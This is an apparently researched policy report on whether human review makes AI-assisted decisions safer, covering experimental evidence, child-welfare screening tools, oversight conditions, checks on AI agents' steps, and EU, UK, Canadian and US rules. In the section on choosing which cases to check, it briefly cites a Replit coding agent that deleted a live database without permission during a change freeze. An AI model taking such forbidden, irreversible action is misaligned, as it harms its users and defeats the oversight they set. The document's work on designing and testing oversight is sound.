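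The right comparison depends on the decision an organisation faces. A hospital whose doctors will make the diagnoses in any case needs to know whether they do better with AI, and on average people in the experiments did. An agency that plans to run a system and is considering adding reviewers needs to compare the system with and without them. The overall figure of minus 0.23 is not that comparison, because in some of the experiments the human was the better partner. The separate figures show that, on average, adding people made the results worse when the AI was better at the task and improved them when the people were better.

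As systems improve, AI will do better than people at more tasks. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's o3, by then an old model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of those cases did so in 15.9 per cent. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article, warns doctors that their supervision may sometimes make AI less accurate.

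An organisation may not know which group its task belongs to. Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that many organisations overestimate how effective their existing systems are.

Newer syntheses mostly measure whether language models help clinicians, which does not show how well clinicians catch the models' errors. Bokov and colleagues cite two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The effects varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that the studies were biased or that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

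The older meta-analysis also has limits. Its participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and results varied greatly between experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles ordinary review. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference on average.

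A more serious limit is that these experiments often give the person and the AI the same information. Gaudeul and colleagues did this deliberately, and the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues pasted the written case into the model. The best reason for having a reviewer who is less accurate than the system is that the reviewer may know something the system does not, and this design rules that out. The results therefore apply mostly to reviewers who have only the system's own data.

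### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. An organisation may require a person to approve some of these steps. The experiments with doctors, recruiters and lenders are only indirect evidence about this kind of review, because the participants judged one short answer or recommendation at a time.

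The experiments suggest that approving an agent's actions is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. To judge whether an agent should delete a file, a reviewer may have to know what the file contains, what the agent did earlier and what it will do next, because a request that looks harmless on its own can be part of a mistaken plan.

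The number of requests adds to the difficulty. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each request needs about half an hour, while one who spends five minutes needs almost 17 hours. The reviewer will therefore have to approve most requests at a glance. If nearly all of them are harmless, the reviewer will probably also become worse at noticing the few that are not.

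If an agent skips a necessary step, such as backing up a database before changing it, reviewers receive no request to approve the omission. A reviewer who sees only the requests could judge every one correctly and still miss the error. The doctors who checked AI-written messages, by contrast, could notice what was missing by comparing each draft with the patient's question.

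## When does human review help?

In most of the experiments, the reviewer and the AI had the same information. Staff who handle real cases often have information that the system lacks, and they provide the best evidence that review can work.

### What the staff knew

Call screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses government records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a screener could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

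A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros to the model, so a score could leave out part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and to about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores should have been higher, but for only 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reasons for concern.

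The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the calls that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory. But they also declined 34 per cent of all calls with that label, so they would probably have declined many of the wrongly labelled ones even without noticing anything odd about the score.

The screeners had heard the call, which the model had no data on, and they could look up the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages helped, but they could not test this using past decisions. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Over the 17 months of faulty scores that the study covers, the screeners made up for the fault in many cases but do not seem to have discovered it.

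In a later study of the same tool, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool sent investigators to 50.2 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap had been 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so the screeners prevented the tool from widening the gap but barely narrowed it.

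The same analysis shows that correcting the data can reverse a finding about accuracy. With the data first available, the tool alone appeared more accurate than the screeners by 4.5 percentage points. After the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were ahead by 2 points. Both figures measure how well decisions matched the events the tool predicts, but the screeners were trying to decide whether a visit was needed, not to predict those events.

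*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial involving 4,681 children reported to child protection services in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a machine-learning model's score, which was based mainly on the family's history with the agency. The model had no data on the new allegation, so a child with no history could have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate.

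Teams with access to the score investigated no more families than teams without it, but they were better at choosing which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when the team had no score. Children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference just short of statistical significance. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was also lower in that group, and that difference was statistically significant.

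Teams that could see the scores decided against investigating some children with the top score of 20. Those children later suffered, on average, about as much harm as children overall. When teams had no access to the scores, the children they passed over with the same score later suffered much more harm. Seeing the score seems to have prompted teams to look harder at what had changed in a family, and they could then set the score aside for good reasons.

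The trial shows that a sound tool helped the workers, but it did not directly measure how much the workers' own judgement added. The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, workers using it did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

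University advisers also seem to add knowledge that software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,269 meetings between students and five advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students who might be in academic trouble. The researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. They estimated that about two in three actions plausibly drew on other knowledge, such as a student's money troubles or career plans. The test cannot prove that those actions helped. Eleven institutions tried the same advising programme and only Georgia State found significant benefits, so its results may not carry over to other institutions.

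*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why outside knowledge matters. A reference to an invented court judgment can look exactly like a reference to a real one. A person who reads only the document cannot tell them apart, and neither can a second or third reader, so someone has to look up the judgment. That is how a university researcher exposed a fabricated quotation in a report by the consultancy Deloitte that the Australian government had published.

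### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer can reliably prevent a harm only if four conditions are met: some action would prevent it, and the reviewer knows about the danger and the action, is able to carry it out, and wants to.

- **Causal power** is the means to change the system or its effects. A stop button provides it, but not if the button is broken or if managers ignore the reviewer's decisions.
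- **Epistemic access** is enough knowledge of the situation to see what is going wrong and what would help. It need not be complete.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and follow through. A reviewer may lose it through exhaustion, or because the work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions** means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must both find the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings may have conflicting aims.

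All four conditions are necessary, so extra training cannot make up for a missing override button. How much of each is enough depends on the decision, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not set a threshold. An organisation can therefore use the conditions to find out why its review fails, but not to prove that it works.

In their view, the first three conditions also make a reviewer morally responsible. Reviewers' own sense of responsibility may depend on these conditions too. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

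Poland's job centres show how an organisation can give staff the power to override a system and then take it away in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used a profiling system with fixed scoring rules to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. The system put about a third of them in a category that excluded them from most employment programmes. They could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, so it was especially important for advisers to correct wrong profiles.

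Advisers had the authority to override the system's profiles, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to check against a person's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An adviser under such a ban lacked causal power, even though the official rules allowed overrides. Advisers who only expected trouble for overriding still had a reason to leave a wrong profile unchanged.

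Much of the research on why people defer to machines concerns the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, adds the influence of policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology itself. Better warnings about automation bias would have done little to help an adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides.

Reporting requirements can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who have to write a report whenever they disagree with the system may accept an output they know is wrong. This complicates the EDPS's advice to record and analyse every override. An organisation could reduce the problem by asking for an equally short explanation whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

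### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

People who see a system's output first tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before they decide partly reduced this effect but also made them like the system less.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's output has a drawback when the system is usually right, as the GPT-4 trial suggested, so it is more promising when reviewers have their own evidence. The Colorado teams used a mild version, reading out the full account of the call before anyone looked up the score. Grimon and Mills did not test other arrangements, so it is unclear how much this helped.

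Recording the first judgement also lets an organisation see how often the system's output changes a reviewer's mind. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 asks institutions to test periodically how well their staff decide without the system, which would show whether staff are losing the skills they need to check its output.

For decisions with legal effects or a serious impact on people's rights, the checklist calls for at least two independent reviewers, a record of how often they disagree, and a decision in advance about who settles disagreements. The EDPS explains that seeing the first reviewer's decision lets the second reflect on it, but also makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes. In the laboratory, pairs found more hidden targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. In Colorado, the score seemed to help larger teams more, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm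 this, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

### Attention and workload

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, so some systems for checking X-ray images of bags insert pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond and immediately learns whether they caught the threat. The EDPS recommends the technique, known as threat image projection, but reports no figures on how much it improves detection.

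The same idea works in principle for other decisions. If a system gets one output in 100 wrong, and the organisation adds four planted errors to every 100 outputs, a reviewer will see an error about every 20 cases instead of every 100. The organisation has to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone and pay for the extra checking. The EDPS checklist recommends running such exercises regularly and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, provided that the exercises harm neither the reviewers' performance nor the people affected by the decisions.

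Attention also depends on workload. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or answers where the AI was likely to have given undeserved points. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they are better evidence about motivation than about how many errors reviewers catch.

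The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks for staff who make emotionally demanding or high-stakes decisions. A maximum helps only if it reflects how long a proper check takes. If checking a benefit claim takes ten minutes, an officer can check about 40 in a seven-hour day, so a limit of 100 would not prevent rushed checks. Some cases will need much longer. In Colorado, the reduction in harm came almost entirely from complex cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes.

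### Choosing which cases to check

Organisations can give reviewers more time for each case by sending them only cases where the system is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. For example, if a model that classifies photographs of skin conditions proposes only eczema, the system gives that answer without review, but if it proposes eczema and psoriasis, a doctor chooses between them. In experiments on certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set.

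However, in this example the set will omit the right answer up to 5 per cent of the time. That figure is an average, so the method may do much worse for a small group of patients, and it may fail altogether if new patients differ from those used to set it up. A system can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a rule that refers only uncertain cases to a person will not catch these errors. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

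Random checks of the cases the system handles alone can reveal such errors. The EDPS warns that these checks usually come after the decision has taken effect, and that a small sample may contain few people from the group the system treats badly. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

With AI agents, the organisation also has to decide how many steps an agent may take between checks. Li and colleagues suggest calculating this from p, the probability that each step is right given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that L steps in a row are right is then p^L, so an organisation that wants this probability to be at least τ can allow at most ln τ ÷ ln p steps, rounded down. If p is 95 per cent, an agent can take 13 steps and still have at least a 50 per cent chance of getting them all right.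 For a 90 per cent chance, the organisation has to check after every two steps.

The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of p, and reviewers will miss some errors at each check. Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action, however few steps have passed. They cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on changes.

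### Authority to stop the system

A screener in Allegheny County could override a wrong score, but the system might produce another on the next call. The EDPS therefore wants operators to be able to halt a whole system when they suspect a lasting fault. No experiment has compared organisations with and without this power, so the argument for it relies on cases in which people noticed a problem but could not act.

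In 2020, when students could not sit exams, the exams regulator Ofqual set their grades with a formula that relied on each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the formula. Similarly, a compliance officer warned the head of her department about false Robodebt debts, but could not stop the department from raising them.

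People other than frontline staff can also hold this power. Gaube and colleagues describe a compliance officer who studies a hospital's patient reports and can require the hospital to retrain its model. The organisation also needs another way to make decisions while the system is off. Otherwise, staff may hesitate to halt a faulty benefits system because claimants would not get paid.

### What does 95 per cent agreement mean?

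Organisations often judge human review by how often people agree with the system. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean VioGén is very good, or that officers approve whatever it recommends.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every recommendation is either right or wrong, and that officers change 50 out of 1,000. In each of the invented cases below, officers agree with 95 per cent of the recommendations.

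| Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

The officers are perfect in the first case, but in the last they do no better than if they had picked 50 recommendations at random. The agreement rate does limit how much review can reduce errors, because officers can correct only the recommendations they change. At 95 per cent agreement, review can lower the error rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the tool is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, some errors will remain.

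Less agreement would not necessarily be better, since a biased model swayed even the recruiters and lenders who often rejected its recommendations. It is more useful to know whether reviewers disagree more often when the system is wrong than when it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues could check this because they could recalculate the scores. The Spanish police could learn something similar by planting errors or having officers record their own assessment before they see the system's.

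They would find it harder to learn from what happens later. If VioGén rates a woman as high risk and the police protect her, the absence of an attack could mean that the rating was wrong or that the protection worked.

### Faults that better review leaves in place

These measures work best when a careful person can find evidence of the error, as the Allegheny screeners could when the score left out something in a family's records.

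The screeners were less able to catch a score that was calculated correctly but still misleading. The tool partly predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which depends on the agency's own decisions as well as on the danger to the child. If staff had removed children from some families too readily in the past, the model would have learned to give similar families high scores. A screener who looked up those families' records would find that they matched the score. The screeners offset much of the tool's racial gap, perhaps because they relied heavily on what callers told them. But they could not tell the county how to correct the model, and the remaining gap was about as large as it had been before the tool was introduced.

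Reviewers also cannot decide whether a system should exist. Even with enough time, training and freedom to override, Poland's advisers could not have changed the rule that excluded people in the lowest category from most programmes, though they could have moved many people into a better one. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

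## What does the law ask for before deployment?

Some laws treat human review as an alternative to other safeguards. Under EU and UK data protection law, the special rules for automated decisions don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, Canada's directive for federal departments and the US government's memo on AI make review one duty among several, and also require someone to test or assess the system. None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

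### When a reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result.

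These limits do not apply if a human takes part in the decision, which leaves the gap that Green criticised. As early as 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. In 2019 the UK regulator, the ICO, summarised the existing advice, saying that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation and that they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

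Courts have also looked at what reviewers actually did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

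The rule is harder to apply when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A loan applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

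The Court of Justice wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

After SCHUFA, how strongly the score influenced a refusal matters more than whether a bank employee signed it. But the court did not define "strongly", so a lender that rejects one recommendation in five cannot be sure whether Article 22 applies. The test also does not consider the score's quality, so a bank that almost always follows a very accurate score is more clearly within Article 22 than one that follows a poor score half the time.

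The GDPR also requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it bases significant decisions about people on extensive automated evaluation of them. This duty, in Article 35, is not limited to solely automated decisions, so a lender with diligent loan officers must still assess whether its scoring is necessary and proportionate. If a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, the lender must consult the regulator, which can forbid the processing. But Article 35 does not prescribe a test of whether the score predicts repayment.

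### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an organisation can no longer plausibly avoid the definition by having a clerk approve everything. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

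In the same reform, Parliament made automated decisions easier to use. Most no longer need a contract, legal authorisation or consent. Tighter restrictions mainly cover decisions using sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant automated decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. An employer that admits its reviewers are nominal can therefore often keep the system if it offers these safeguards. Other data protection duties still apply, including impact assessments.

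With Parliament's approval, a minister may declare that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. The test is already weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". It seems that a decision would not count as entirely automated even if the official never used that opportunity.

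For most organisations, the details depend on guidance that is still unfinished. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft published on 31 March that will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026). Until 20 November, it was also collecting evidence on AI agents for the code, including on how organisations log what agents do and who is legally responsible for the data (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

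The ICO's basic test, which it applied in its work on recruitment, is whether a human can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers. Inside Privacy reports that many of those employers had described their tools as only supporting human decisions.

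A reviewer may pass this test and still miss most errors, as even the very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

### Design before review in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, most directly addresses whether human review can stand in for a sound system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Unlike the GDPR, the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so Robodebt and MiDAS, which applied fixed rules, would probably fall outside it.

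Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible, and then to add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, train them. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

Suppose a provider finds that its benefit-fraud model flags too many honest claimants in one age group. If new training data or a different model would correct this, the provider has to make that change rather than tell the agency's officers to watch for the error. Human review is appropriate for the errors that remain, such as flagging the occasional honest claimant whose circumstances look suspicious on paper.

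The provider itself judges what is feasible and acceptable. For most of the listed high-risk uses outside biometrics, it also assesses its own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before it is sold. Article 9 does require testing before the system goes on the market, against measures and thresholds the provider has set in advance.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the circumstances, they must be able to:

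- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

Under the article, oversight is especially relevant to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which fits the order in Article 9. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if applying it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in a case like the Detroit arrest.

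Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 is hard to enforce because an inspector can see that an organisation assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would catch and overturn a wrong output. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, which even perfect training records would not have shown.

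An inspector could learn more by asking for test results. Article 9 requires tests of compliance with the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, so providers arguably must test whether people can oversee the system. But a provider's test with its own participants would not show how a deployer's staff perform when they are busy, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

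### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Any input data they control must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

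The duty to suspend falls on the deployer, and no individual reviewer can fulfil it. Suppose an EU agency found, as DWP did, that its model worked less well for some age groups. It could take its officers' review into account when judging how serious the risk was. If the risk was still unacceptable, it would have to switch the model off, however many officers it employed. Deciding when a difference between age groups becomes unacceptable would be difficult, and the Act gives no figure.

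Article 27 comes closest to requiring a decision about whether to deploy. Before first using most kinds of listed high-risk system, public bodies and companies that provide public services must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. Companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, the likely harms, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if those harms occur. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

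They do not need the authority's approval, though, and Article 27 contains no explicit rule that stops them from going ahead after a bad assessment. Article 27 does not cover an ordinary private employer that screens job applications with AI, even though recruitment is a high-risk use, but Article 26 would still apply.

Deployers can also take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this happens if a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become responsible for design, testing and documentation. This is one of the few legal rules aimed directly at misapplication. Providers cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service if their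 marketing promotes those uses.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a few uses of AI outright. One ban covers using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. An officer who merely approves the prediction would not meet this exception, because it depends on the evidence the officer has.

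### The postponement

None of the duties in Articles 9, 14, 26 and 27 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

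If a system is on the market or in use before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Private companies have no final deadline, and new copies of the same model can stay on sale as long as the design remains the same.

This could discourage providers from redesigning flawed systems, which is the preferred remedy under Article 9. A provider that substantially redesigns a flawed recruitment tool in 2028 will have to meet all the new requirements, while one that leaves the flaw in place and advises customers to check the output carefully will not. Data protection and discrimination law will still apply to both.

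The same regulation softened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Does adding a person make a system low-risk?

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, a provider generally cannot avoid the considerable work required for a high-risk system by adding a human reviewer. The general rule in the section on human involvement is that such involvement "has no effect on the classification", whether or not the reviewer has any power, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Bauer reads the guidelines less strictly, as saying that a person makes no difference if he or she cannot in practice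 overturn the output.

The Act exempts some systems that perform a listed task without materially influencing the decision. The provider has to show that its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. The human's role can help show that the system's task is minor, but the provider cannot get the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

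Software counts as preparation if, for example, it sorts school applications by the year group applied for or gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. Software that recommends a result in a particular case does not qualify, even if an officer makes the final decision. A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability, health or economic situation, can never use the exemption.

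One of the four exemptions depends on the quality of human review. It covers software that compares finished decisions with past patterns, provided the software does not replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". The Commission takes this to mean review that is "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the software's flag.

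The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system. A company that wrongly classes its product as low-risk may therefore sell it for some time before an authority objects.

### Rules for governments in Canada and the United States

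Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It took effect in April 2019, and the Treasury Board revised it in June 2025. It covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so it still applies when a person signs off on the decisions. It also covers older technology, such as fixed-rule systems.

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the project at one of four impact levels. The department must also test for bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. Outside experts review all systems above the lowest level. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and the system needs approval from the head of the department or the Treasury Board.

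Departments earn credit on the questionnaire for many safeguards, one of which is letting staff override the system. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available credit has its risk score cut by 15 per cent, but an override button alone would earn far too little to qualify. The cut can move a project from just above the boundary down to the second level, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

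The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI that meets this definition counts as high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices. Before deployment, they must test high-impact AI in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use, even if the vendor will not share the underlying model. They must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefits and risks. Someone independent of the project must review the assessment, and the agency must record who accepts the remaining risk. Agencies must also monitor the system, train and assess the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal.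 If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. In December 2025, memo M-26-04 added conditions for buying language models but did not replace M-25-21.

The memo does not bind states or counties, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud findings, Allegheny County's screening tool or the judge in *Loomis*. It also excludes national security systems, and the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so neither would govern a strike like the one in Minab.

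### How the rules compare

| Rule | Requires human review? | Requires proof that review works? | Requires testing before use? | Requires a decision on whether to deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, for some automated decisions | No, but nominal review does not count | No specific accuracy test | Impact assessment; regulator can forbid use |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | On request, for significant automated decisions | No, but involvement must be "meaningful" | No | Not in these provisions; wider data protection law requires impact assessments |
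| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Yes | No minimum catch rate | Yes, by the provider | Rights assessment for some deployers; some uses banned |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at the top two impact levels | No | Yes, including for bias | Impact assessment; senior approval at the top two levels |
| US memo M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Partly: staff need training and assessment | Yes | Impact assessment and acceptance of risk; stop if non-compliant |

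Lawmakers and courts have dealt with nominal human review in two ways. The UK test is whether the human's involvement is meaningful, and the Court of Justice considers how strongly the decision draws on the score. Both tests require evidence of how decisions are made in practice, which the person affected seldom has. The AI Act, Canada's directive and the US memo mostly avoid this problem by basing the main duties on the system's purpose. This is easier to enforce because it is easier to establish that a tool is used for recruitment than that a busy recruiter is exercising independent judgment.

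The purpose-based approach still lets organisations meet the oversight duty only on paper. The UK regulator, the ICO, acknowledges in its draft impact assessment (2026) evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Requiring organisations to test reviewers with planted errors would give regulators firmer evidence to inspect. But the tests would be expensive for small deployers, and a single pass mark would make little sense for both cancer scans and parking permits.

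Complying with these rules does not make a decision lawful, either. The Commission's guidelines note that listing a system as high-risk does not in itself make it legal to use. A Robodebt officer who checked the arithmetic before approving a debt based on averaged income would still have approved an unlawful debt.

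## Does the system fit the decision and the setting?

An organisation can rule out some systems before testing them. If a use is unlawful, or if the system predicts the wrong thing, neither high accuracy nor human review will make it suitable. Finding this out early also avoids wasted work. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that teams often leave problems such as poor data until late in a project, when they have already invested in the idea and are reluctant to consider another.

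### What is the problem, and would a simpler change solve it?

The Center for Democracy & Technology's guide *To AI or Not to AI* (2025) advises public agencies to pick a priority problem and list possible solutions before considering AI. They then assess whether AI is a viable solution and compare it with the others.

A court that wants fewer defendants to miss their hearings could buy software that predicts who will fail to appear, and detain those people before trial. It could also send reminders or help with transport. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that organisations that start from prediction tend to choose measures that suit it, such as detention, without exploring ways to help people.

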